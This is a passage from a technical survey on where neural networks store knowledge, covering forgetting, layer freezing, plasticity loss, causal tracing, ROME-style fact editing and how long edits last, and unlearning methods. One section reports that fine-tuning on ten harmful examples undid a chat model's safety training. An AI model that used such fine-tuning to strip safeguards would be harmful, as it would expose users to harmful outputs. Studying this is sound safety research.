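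Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers fine-tuned copies of it on half of the old questions for one pass and tested them on the other half, as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test. Accuracy on the other half was near 100% for copies taken after those 150 steps and 96% for copies taken at the end of training. The model had kept nearly all the facts but had mostly lost the ability to produce them in response to the questions, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

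They then looked for ways to prevent it. In every row below, the model answered more than 99% of the new questions correctly.

| Method | Accuracy on old questions after the new ones |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% |
| Subtracting an estimate of the harmful weight change | 22.6% |
| Freezing the input embeddings and the lowest 8 layers | 39.7% |
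| Freezing the input embeddings and the lowest 7 layers, stopping early | 44.2% |
| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 76.9% |

The researchers chose the lowest layers because of how the model changed. Shifts in its representations seemed to begin there and accumulate on the way up. The theory they offer gives weaker support. For a simplified network of L layers, they prove that the final output shifts by at most

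L ε (1 + δ)^(L−1) ‖X⁰‖

where ε limits the change in each layer's weights, δ limits the original size of those weights, and ‖X⁰‖ is the size of the input. This bound depends on the number of layers and ignores their position, so it gives no reason to prefer freezing the lower ones.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The image networks and the language model both kept most of what they needed for the old task even though their answers became much worse, which is the experiments' most important result for durability. The evidence for the image networks is a probe, and for the language model it is recovery on questions left out of the retraining.

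Changes in the upper layers alone were enough to cause more than half of the fall in accuracy on the old questions. With the lowest seven layers frozen, accuracy still fell by about 56 points, compared with 89 points when nothing was frozen.

The language model still differs from the image networks in one way. It lost another 33 points when its lower layers were allowed to change, while the lower stages of the image networks hardly changed. The tasks may explain this. New photographs contain much the same edges and colours as old ones, but thousands of unfamiliar names require the lower layers of a language model to combine tokens in new ways. Freezing seven or eight layers also left less than half of the model's weights free to change, so part of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights. Freezing the same number of upper layers instead would separate this effect from the benefit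 of protecting the lower layers.

There is another reason to expect freezing the lower layers to help, regardless of what they store. A frozen component computes the same function as before, but its output still changes if its inputs change. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, showed this with an image classifier that had learned 20 of the CIFAR-100 classes and then learned to read digits in photographs. Aguilar froze the 70% of units that contributed most and, in one version, also cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones. That version kept 57.3% accuracy on the old classes. With the connections left in place, freezing the chosen units preserved less accuracy than freezing a random selection of the same size.

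If developers freeze an upper layer of a transformer but train the lower ones, the inputs that the frozen layer receives through the residual stream change. If they instead freeze the embeddings and layers 1 to k, each text still produces exactly the same vectors at the output of layer k. Any forgetting must then come from changes in how the later layers use those vectors.

### Forgetting less by learning less

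Freezing can also preserve old content just by preventing new learning. Zheng and colleagues' tests on more realistic tasks show this drawback. The first column of figures shows how often a chat model complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on ten examples that undermine its safety training, so lower is better. The other columns show average scores after a sequence of eight or ten tasks, which depend on both how well the model retained earlier tasks and how well it learned later ones.

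| Frozen layers | Harmful compliance | Varied instructions | Edited facts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 47.4 | 62.5 | 36.0 |
| Lowest 1, after the first task | – | 47.8 | 70.9 | 37.0 |
| Lowest 2, after the first task | – | 48.8 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| Lowest 3, from the start | 79.6% | 53.2 | 53.8 | 33.7 |
| Lowest 6, from the start | 1.2% | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.3 |

Freezing six layers almost completely protected the safety behaviour. It also helped when the model had to follow varied instructions, but hurt when the model had to learn new facts. A low rate of harmful compliance could mean either that the safety training survived or that the frozen model never learned the ten harmful examples.

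Kaplan and colleagues measured the trade-off by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, training only certain components each time. They then tested it on other facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning.

| Weights that could change | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| One type of attention matrix (value) | 0.5% | 90.1% |
| All attention weights | 1.0% | 93.1% |
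| MLP matrix that holds the value vectors | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| MLP matrices that compute the match strengths | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| All MLP weights | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All weights, with no new facts in the training data | – | 95.8% |

The last row shows that fine-tuning did little harm until it introduced new facts. In the other rows, accuracy on the known facts mostly fell as the model learned more new ones, whichever component the researchers trained. This pattern does not hold at the top of the table, where the model learned almost nothing new. Training the single attention matrix also gave lower accuracy on the known facts in the training data, so that model may have learned the question format less well.

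The amount of new factual learning predicted forgetting more reliably than the type of component trained. Although this table makes training attention look safer than training MLPs, training all the attention weights in two models with 7 to 8 billion weights allowed enough new learning to cause forgetting again. In those models, the known facts were protected only when training was limited to a single attention matrix.

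The training method can change even that relationship. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes a model for giving different output probabilities from an earlier copy of itself. The model learned 93.4% of the new facts and kept 90.8% accuracy on the known ones. When they instead penalized how far the weights moved, accuracy on the known facts was only 80.9% at a similar level of new learning. This agrees with the frozen-feature example, in which the direction of a weight change mattered more than its size.

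Aguilar found that models that had learned the same amount differed greatly in how much they forgot. He taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts and recorded its lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of general ability, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Weights kept fixed | Lowest general test score | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 57.7% | – |
| None | 26.3% | 98.8% |
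| Attention | 35.6% | 99.0% |
| Attention and a random 35.2% of MLP weights | 42.6% | 99.4% |
| Attention and the highest-scoring 35.2% of MLP weights | 50.2% | 99.0% |

The two last rows freeze the same number of weights, so the 7.6-point difference comes from which ones. To choose them, Aguilar ran a few short texts through the model and gave the weight that connects input j to unit i the score

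πᵢⱼ = rᵢ² E[xⱼ²]

where E[xⱼ²] is the average squared activity of input j on those texts and rᵢ² estimates how much a change in unit i is amplified further on. A weight scores highly if its input is often active on ordinary text and its output has a large effect. This applies the idea of overlap to individual weights, since changing a weight cannot disturb an old answer if its input is inactive when the model produces that answer.

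The test used a high learning rate to make forgetting severe, and a lower rate would leave less to protect. An established score based on loss gradients did about as well as Aguilar's, at 51.1%. Still, the result shows that the choice of individual weights can affect how much earlier learning survives, even when the component and the amount of new learning are nearly the same.

Freezing more or fewer layers can also change which remedies for forgetting perform best. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, compared five such methods on five image datasets. They trained only the last one, two, three or six blocks of a ResNet-18 network, or all eight, and ranked the methods by final accuracy each time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ for each dataset ranged from 0.49 to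 0.79. Five methods form ten pairs, so an average of 0.49 means that two or three pairs typically swapped places between rankings.

Forgetting generally increased with the number of trainable blocks. But the network started from random weights, so the frozen blocks held no learned content for freezing to protect. A likely explanation for the reduced forgetting is that the trainable blocks received unchanging inputs and had less freedom to alter old answers. Iordache and colleagues kept each method's settings the same at every depth, so some changes in the methods' ranking may reflect poorly suited settings.

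### When a network can no longer learn

If old content survives because the network has stopped learning, its survival is weak evidence of where the content is stored. This loss of the ability to keep learning, called loss of plasticity, differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which the network learns the new material and loses the old.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, demonstrated loss of plasticity by training an image classifier on a sequence of 2,000 tasks. Each task was to distinguish a new pair of ImageNet classes, using 1,200 training images. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The classifier did not have to remember earlier tasks, so forgetting cannot explain the decline.

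The researchers reset the output layer's weights to zero before each task, so any lasting damage had accumulated somewhere in the layers below. Penalizing large weights reduced the loss of plasticity, and continually resetting a small share of little-used units to random weights appeared to prevent it altogether.

Large language models might have escaped the problem because of their size or because their training data change less abruptly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), using transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding weights. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it improved.

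Practice with other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later it made Vietnamese harder, from the first cycle onward in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The number T of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline began roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights. For a billion weights, the formula gives about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation from much smaller models. If it holds, a larger model can train for longer before the loss appears, but doubling its size less than doubles that time.

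Models can lose plasticity without abrupt changes of task. Three of the smaller models did so when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages. But abrupt changes may make the loss worse. It took 320 billion tokens of alternating languages for the model with 27 million weights to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 475 billion tokens of the mixture. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise reports that the problem is smaller when tasks change gradually.

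Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also measured some signs of damage layer by layer. More than 95% of the MLP units in the eighth layer of the 53-million-weight model became dormant, meaning far less active than the layer's average, as did nearly 80% of those in the tenth layer of the 106-million-weight model. Attention also changed across whole layers. It narrowed to very few positions in the text in the first layer of the 12-million-weight model and the ninth layer of the 53-million-weight model (which later recovered), but spread almost evenly over all positions in the eleventh layer of the 106-million-weight model.

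None of these signs reliably tracked the loss of plasticity. In the 12-million-weight model, for example, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but the model's ability to learn Vietnamese kept getting worse. A layer full of dormant units may cause slow learning, or both may result from the long training. Researchers could test this by resetting one layer at a time and measuring whether learning speeds up.

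Tests of proposed causes have also had mixed results. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) links the loss to units that stop responding and to units that become copies of one another. Copies are hard to separate because units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same updates. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) proposes that some activation functions gradually push units toward inactivity. In networks with layer normalization, a rescaling step that transformers also use, blocking this mechanism did not reduce the loss, which was 10.7 points with the block and 10.5 without it.

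There is a more exact account of which layers can learn in a simplified network without nonlinear steps. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) starts from the size of the gradient at layer l:

‖gradient at layer l‖ = ‖βₗ‖ × ‖hₗ₋₁‖

Here hₗ₋₁ is the signal arriving at layer l from the input below, and βₗ is the error signal arriving from the output above. A layer can learn from an example only if both are nonzero. Suppose that in a six-layer network the input signal reaches only layers 1 to 3, and the error signal reaches only layers 6 and 5. No layer receives both, so the network learns nothing from the example even though its answer is wrong. If the error signal reached down to layer 2, layers 2 and 3 could learn.

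In this account, plasticity depends on position, which varies with the example as well as the network. Two examples can reach different layers, and a network may learn one easily but be unable to learn the other. The account does not yet explain the slow decline in trained language models, whose nonlinear steps and residual connections make a complete loss of signal less likely.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, try to measure both plasticity and the preservation of old content from the weights alone. For a weight matrix W and a changed version W̃, they use

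loss of stability = ‖W − W̃‖²

loss of plasticity = ‖W̃ᵀW̃ − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The second quantity is zero when the matrix preserves the lengths of the vectors it receives. If W stretches one direction by 2 and shrinks another to 0.5, its plasticity score is (4 − 1)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 9.56. The closest matrix with a score of zero leaves both directions at 1, and moving to it costs 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 in stability.

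Resetting matrices this way before new data arrived worked better than ordinary training in tests on images, text and reinforcement learning. But the researchers assumed continued access to the old data, so the network could relearn whatever the reset had damaged. The experiments therefore do not show that old content survives the reset without that data. The stability measure is also a poor guide to damage, because it measures only the distance between weights.

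Loss of plasticity can also make unlearning look durable in a relearning test, because the model has become worse at learning in general. Training a copy of the model on unrelated new material, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese, would help detect this.

A network can also retain old content while still learning well. Aguilar taught a vision model to recognize objects from three-dimensional point clouds, then tested it on ordinary photographs, where it had originally scored 72.8%. Fine-tuning all its weights at a high learning rate reduced this to 2.5%. When Aguilar froze the original network and added new MLP units for the new task, the model scored 72.5% on photographs and 86.8% on point clouds.

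## Locating a fact in a language model and editing it

Knowledge editing can target a single fact, whereas freezing acts on whole groups of weights. Researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, for example placing the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The natural approach is to find the weights that hold the old fact and change those. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed causal tracing to find the fact and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change it. ROME works well, but in later experiments the location that tracing gave for a fact barely predicted where an edit of that fact would succeed.

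### Causal tracing on one prompt

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" through GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights in 28 layers. The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save every vector it computes.
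2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the clean vector. The later layers then compute normally from this mixture.

The tracing effect is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run. For example, if restoring a vector raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the lost probability. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where the model carries information about the answer.

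Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one residual stream vector at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle") raised it by up to 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15. To separate the MLPs' contribution from attention's, they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at that token, which raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs raised it by only 1.6.

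In another test, they restored a vector in a low layer but held the later MLPs at their corrupted outputs. The restored vector then had no effect, so the model depends on those MLPs to get from the subject's name to the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve a subject's attributes and that attention later carries those attributes to the end of the prompt. These two roles resemble the lookup layers and extraction components that Guo and colleagues distinguish.

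However, restoring the output of a single MLP generally had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers. Tracing also does not change the weights, so Meng and colleagues tried writing a fact into the weights of a middle layer to test whether those weights can store one.

### The ROME edit

ROME changes the second weight matrix of one MLP. Write this matrix as W, with the value vectors as its columns. If k is the list of match strengths m₁, m₂, …, mₙ for some input, the MLP's output is Wk. Meng and colleagues call this whole list a key, which is a different use of the word from the individual keys kᵢ that produce the match strengths. Their edit is

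Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Ŵ is the edited matrix.
- k\* is the list of match strengths at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
- v\* is the output that the layer should give for the subject. The researchers find it by gradient descent, looking for a vector that makes the new answer probable without changing how the model continues "[subject] is a".
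- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are match strengths from ordinary text. It records which directions such text uses, and how strongly.
- Λ is the error in the layer's present output, v\* − Wk\*, divided by a number that makes the correction exactly the right size.
- The raised T turns a column into a row, so Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a column times a row, which gives a matrix.

Among all the matrices that satisfy Ŵk\* = v\*, this one produces the smallest total squared change in the outputs for ordinary text. The minimum satisfies (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the formula for Ŵ, and the requirement Ŵk\* = v\* fixes Λ.

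Take a layer with two match strengths and two numbers in its output. Suppose W simply copies its input, and ordinary text has supplied the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once. C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The subject's key is k\* = (1, 1), so the layer's output for it is (1, 1), and the researchers want v\* = (1, 3). The calculation is:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| C⁻¹k\* | (0.25, 1) |
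| (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 |
| Λ | (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6) |
| Rows of the change Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ | (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6) |
| Rows of Ŵ | (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6) |

The edited output for the subject is (1, 0.4 + 2.6) = (1, 3), as required. The edit changes the output for the common key (1, 0) only slightly, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4). It changes the output for the key (0, 1) more, from (0, 1) to (0, 2.6), but that key is rare in ordinary text.

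The change is "rank-one", meaning that both its columns are multiples of Λ. In a real model, the edit therefore pushes many value vectors in the same direction by different amounts, rather than replacing just one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify which layer was edited.

The formula also works whatever the layer's old output was. Even if Wk\* were zero and the layer contributed nothing about the subject, the edit would still produce v\* exactly. It needs only a key that distinguishes this subject from others. This suggests that an edit can succeed in a layer that never held the fact.

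In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. When they tried editing different layers, edits at layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results, carried over best to rephrased prompts. They took this as confirmation that tracing had found where facts are stored.

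ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts the changes to the null space, the directions that the model's existing knowledge barely uses.

### Whether the traced location predicts success

Meng and colleagues had compared averages: the layers with large average tracing effects were also good layers to edit on average. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly and found that tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit this model. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, from the first to the last, and measured

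rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as possible.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero in most others. If edits worked best where a fact is stored, the correlation should be positive.

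The researchers also fitted regressions to measure how much of the variance in the rewrite score each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so knowing where the individual fact was located added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer already explained.

The choice of which layer to edit can matter a lot even when the fact's location does not. Suppose tracing places fact A in layer 5 and fact B in layer 20, and edits to either fact score 0.99 at layer 6 and 0.40 at layer 28. The edited layer then explains all the variation in scores. Moving the edit of fact B closer to layer 20 gains nothing, because layer 6 already works well for both facts.

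The real scores probably follow a similar pattern. ROME's average was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% of variance explained by the layer may largely reflect failure at layer 28. This also left little variation for tracing to explain. Success on rephrased prompts, a harder measure, avoids most of this problem because the layer explained only 27.9% of its variance. Tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

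The result held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the spread of facts over many layers does not explain it.

### Erasing, amplifying and forcing a fact

To test whether tracing is a poor guide only to inserting falsehoods, Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, each with ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table shows how much of the variance in success the layer explained alone, and how much the layer and the tracing effect explained together.

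| Task | Goal | ROME: layer alone | ROME: with tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers: with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an error | Make a false answer probable | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Reversal | Restore the answer given to the noisy prompt | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erasing | Make the true answer improbable | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
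| Amplifying | Make the true answer more probable | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Forcing | Get the true answer despite noise on the subject | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Erasing is the most relevant to removing knowledge, and tracing added at most 0.3 points there with any of the four editing methods. However, "erasing" a fact in this experiment only meant making the true answer improbable immediately after the edit. Hase and colleagues did not retrain the models to see whether the facts came back, so they did not test whether editing the traced layer removes a fact more permanently.

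Tracing helped most with forcing, where it added 3.2 points for fine-tuning five layers and 2.7 for fine-tuning one. Forcing and tracing are both meant to recover the true answer from the same noisy prompts. Even for forcing, which has little practical use, the choice of layer was much more informative than tracing.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. They think many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them do. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, their success in writing facts into those layers was not strong evidence about where the model stored the original facts.

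*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific mechanism. An MLP's match strengths can vary between subjects along a direction that has no effect on the next matrix's output. There can also be a dormant direction, which normally has the same value for every subject but would change the answer if it became active.

Suppose two subjects have the values (4, 0) and (0, 0) along the ignored and dormant directions. A researcher copies the first subject's position along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 into the second subject's vector, which moves that vector from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The answer changes because the dormant value has gone from 0 to 2. The intervention created a new pathway by linking a direction that carries information to one that affects the output. As a result, the diagonal appears to be where the model stores the difference between the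 subjects, although the model had never used it for that purpose.

Makelov and colleagues show that changing activations along one direction in this way is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. ROME makes rank-one edits, so it can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

### Editing random attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the same inference for a behaviour, answering questions truthfully. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each, and a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. An established procedure trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It edits these heads by adding the average difference between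 their activations for true and false answers.

With this simple edit, the 16 located heads did much better than 16 random selections of 16 heads each. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model could not do well just by declining to answer. Many researchers would have accepted this result as good evidence that the located heads encode truthfulness.

But the simple edit relies on the same activations as the probes, which gives the located heads an advantage. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, training it to make true answers more probable relative to false ones. In each layer, the edit adds

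(a · o) × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads)

to the residual stream. The list o contains the outputs of the layer's heads, and a determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input. For each chosen head h, b_h is the vector added to its output, and W_h is the matrix that writes this output to the residual stream.

Optimal edits to the located heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked equally well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of these single-head edits were as effective. Probes were not accurate on any of those five heads.

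These results refute the argument that if an edit at some location produces a behaviour, the location must encode it. If edits at several places work equally well, at most one of those places can be the unique location of truthfulness, and an edit's success does not show which. Editing a single head failed to match full fine-tuning for 19 of the 24 heads, so the experiment does not show that all heads are interchangeable. Even a single-head edit could use information from the other heads, because the restriction applied only to b_h, while a could draw on every head in the layer.

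The located heads may still have some special role. Optimal edits there did slightly better than optimal edits at random heads on multiple-choice tests, which compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads could matter more for a model's knowledge than for the text it generates, but they consider the evidence weak. They measured behaviour only with the edits in place, so it is also unknown whether edits at located heads last longer.

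### Choosing the layer by its gradients

If one layer works well for editing nearly all facts, locating each fact separately may be unnecessary. Datta, Liu and Chhabra tested this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) by editing each fact at every layer. They compared the results from each fact's best layer with those from the layer that was best on average, which they call the golden layer. On one standard set of false facts, GPT-2 XL produced the new answer 100% of the time with individually chosen layers and 98.7% with the golden layer. The largest gap was on a set of biographies, where Gemma3-12B scored 93.0% with individually chosen layers and 85.4% with the golden layer.

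The best layers were similar across datasets but differed between models. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that which layer is edited matters more than which fact is edited.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues propose estimating the golden layer from gradients. For each layer L, they calculate

score(L) = sum over facts of g_L(old answer) · g_L(new answer)

where g_L is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. They edit the layer with the highest score. The product measures the overlap between the two answers, as in the frozen-feature model, but across all of the layer's weights.

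On one set of questions, choosing the layer by gradients raised an overall editing score by an average of 8.7% compared with random layers in three models. The average gain over causal tracing was smaller, at 1.9% across three ROME-type methods in GPT-2 XL. On the biographies, accuracy in that model was 68.9% with the layer chosen by tracing, 74.8% with the layer chosen by gradients, and 82.6% with the best fixed layer. Gradients therefore closed less than half of the gap between tracing and the best fixed layer, but using them was at least 30 times faster than trying every layer.

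Selecting layers by averaged tracing results also worked better than selecting them at random. These averages can help find a generally good layer, even though they do not show where to edit a particular fact. But the comparisons measure only whether edits work immediately or after further edits. New facts that are easy to add to a layer may also be easy to lose when the model is fine-tuned on something else.

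### How long edits last

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues measured this loss in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025) across 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning method. They inserted facts, fine-tuned the models on commonsense reasoning questions, and tested the facts again. The table shows how often the models produced the new answer before and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Model | Number of edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
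|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100 | 99.1% → 88.8% | 99.3% → 84.7% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 96.6% → 66.5% | 89.8% → 50.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 80.0% → 58.4% | 97.2% → 67.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 10,000 | 62.6% → 20.3% | 62.3% → 25.8% |
| Llama 2 | 100 | 86.0% → 76.3% | 93.3% → 58.0% |
| Llama 2 | 10,000 | 48.6% → 48.6% | 84.3% → 46.0% |

AlphaEdit lost more points than MEMIT in five of the six rows. Cheng and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit makes its edits in the null space, the directions that hardly affect existing knowledge. An edit there does little harm, but later training can also overwrite it without raising the training loss. They did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, durability depends on the direction of a change within the weights as well as on its depth.

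Researchers tested whether fine-tuning removes more edits when it changes the edited layers. In Llama 2, they fine-tuned only the layers AlphaEdit had changed, only the other layers, or all layers. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, which was already true of 20% of the facts before editing.

| Layers fine-tuned | Success, 100 edits | Success, 1,000 edits | Accuracy on the new task, 100 edits |
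|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 100.0% | 2.2% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| Other layers only | 72.0% | 60.3% | 80.6% |
| All layers | 98.0% | 90.6% | 81.7% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning either group alone removes more edits than fine-tuning all layers. This is doubtful because the last row may contain a copying error. Its two success rates are identical to those they report elsewhere for GPT-2 XL, a different model. In their main results for Llama 2, success rates after fine-tuning all layers with LoRA or a close variant range from 52% to 66%. If the last row is wrong, fine-tuning all layers removes about as many edits as fine-tuning either group.

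The comparison between the two groups does not depend on that row. Freezing the edited layers saved only a few more edits. One likely reason is that the inputs to these layers still changed, as with Aguilar's frozen units. In the two-dimensional example, if fine-tuning elsewhere changes the subject's key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), the edited matrix gives (1, 1.7) instead of (1, 3), so the new answer may disappear even though the matrix has not changed.

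Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that freezing can protect edits when the frozen layers include everything below the edit. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned only the layers above a chosen point. The higher this point, the more edited facts survived. When they fine-tuned only the layers above layer 40, edited facts survived about as well as facts from the original training. They trained models with fewer trainable layers for longer, until they reached the same performance on the new data, so the protection did not come simply from learning less.

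In another test, Wen and Zhang edited layer 10 and then fine-tuned five neighbouring layers at a time. The model lost the most edited facts when those five layers were centred on layer 10, but its retention of original facts hardly depended on which layers they trained. They infer that edited facts are concentrated in one layer, while facts learned in the original training are spread over many.

Edited facts were also less durable than the original ones, even though the new answers started with probabilities above 99%, compared with about 60% for the originals. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992 as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. Partway through the second pass over unrelated text, this had fallen to 0.049, and the leading answer was "Intel". The true answer, Microsoft, did not return to the top three. Cheng and colleagues saw a model's answer change from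 the edited "Philadelphia" to "London" rather than back to the original "Paris". These cases suggest that an edit can do lasting damage to the old fact, but neither group retrained models on related facts to see whether the original answers could be recovered.

Direct evidence on whether the depth of an edit affects its durability is thin. Wen and Zhang's results for Llama3-8B seem to favour upper layers:

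| Editing method | Layers edited | Edited facts kept | Original facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6 | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 1 | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN, which trains a separate network to calculate the changes | 27–32 (the top six) | 81.5% | 81.7% |

However, the methods differ in much more than depth. MALMEN changes six layers and calculates its changes differently, so its better retention may have nothing to do with the depth of those layers.

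Wen and Zhang also varied the layer while keeping the method the same. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits at different layers up to about layer 10 survived fine-tuning equally well, as did edits made by fine-tuning one layer. But these layers are in the lowest quarter of the network, and with only 50 edited facts, a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance. A stronger test would use one method to insert many facts at lower, middle and upper layers, make the edits equally successful at the start, and then give every model the same further training.

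## Why unlearned knowledge returns after further training

Unlearning is meant to leave a model without any answer, usually for a whole topic, whereas an edit gives it a different answer. Developers mostly attempt unlearning by fine-tuning, but a little further training often brings the right answers back. Explanations for this concern either the layers that unlearning changes or the size, direction or duration of the change.

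### How the common methods act on the weights

Ordinary training makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent takes the same steps in the opposite direction on the forget set, which makes that text less probable. This can ruin the model's other abilities, so developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. They call the combination gradient difference:

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

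where α sets the influence of the retain set. The loss on a text with probability p is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Gradient ascent therefore keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less as the text becomes less probable. It treats texts in the forget set like answers that a user has rejected, and minimizes

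loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀))

Here p₀ is the text's probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of this loss with respect to log p is 2σ(β log(p/p₀)), while for gradient ascent it is always 1. Both methods start with a derivative of 1, because p equals p₀ and σ(0) is one half. With β = 1, NPO's derivative has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the text is 100 times less probable than it was at the start.

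RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) scrambles internal activations. For every token in the forget set, it minimizes

‖h − c·u‖²

where h is the token's vector at a chosen layer, u is a random vector and c sets its length. Later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless vector whatever the text is about. A second term keeps the vectors for other texts close to their original values.

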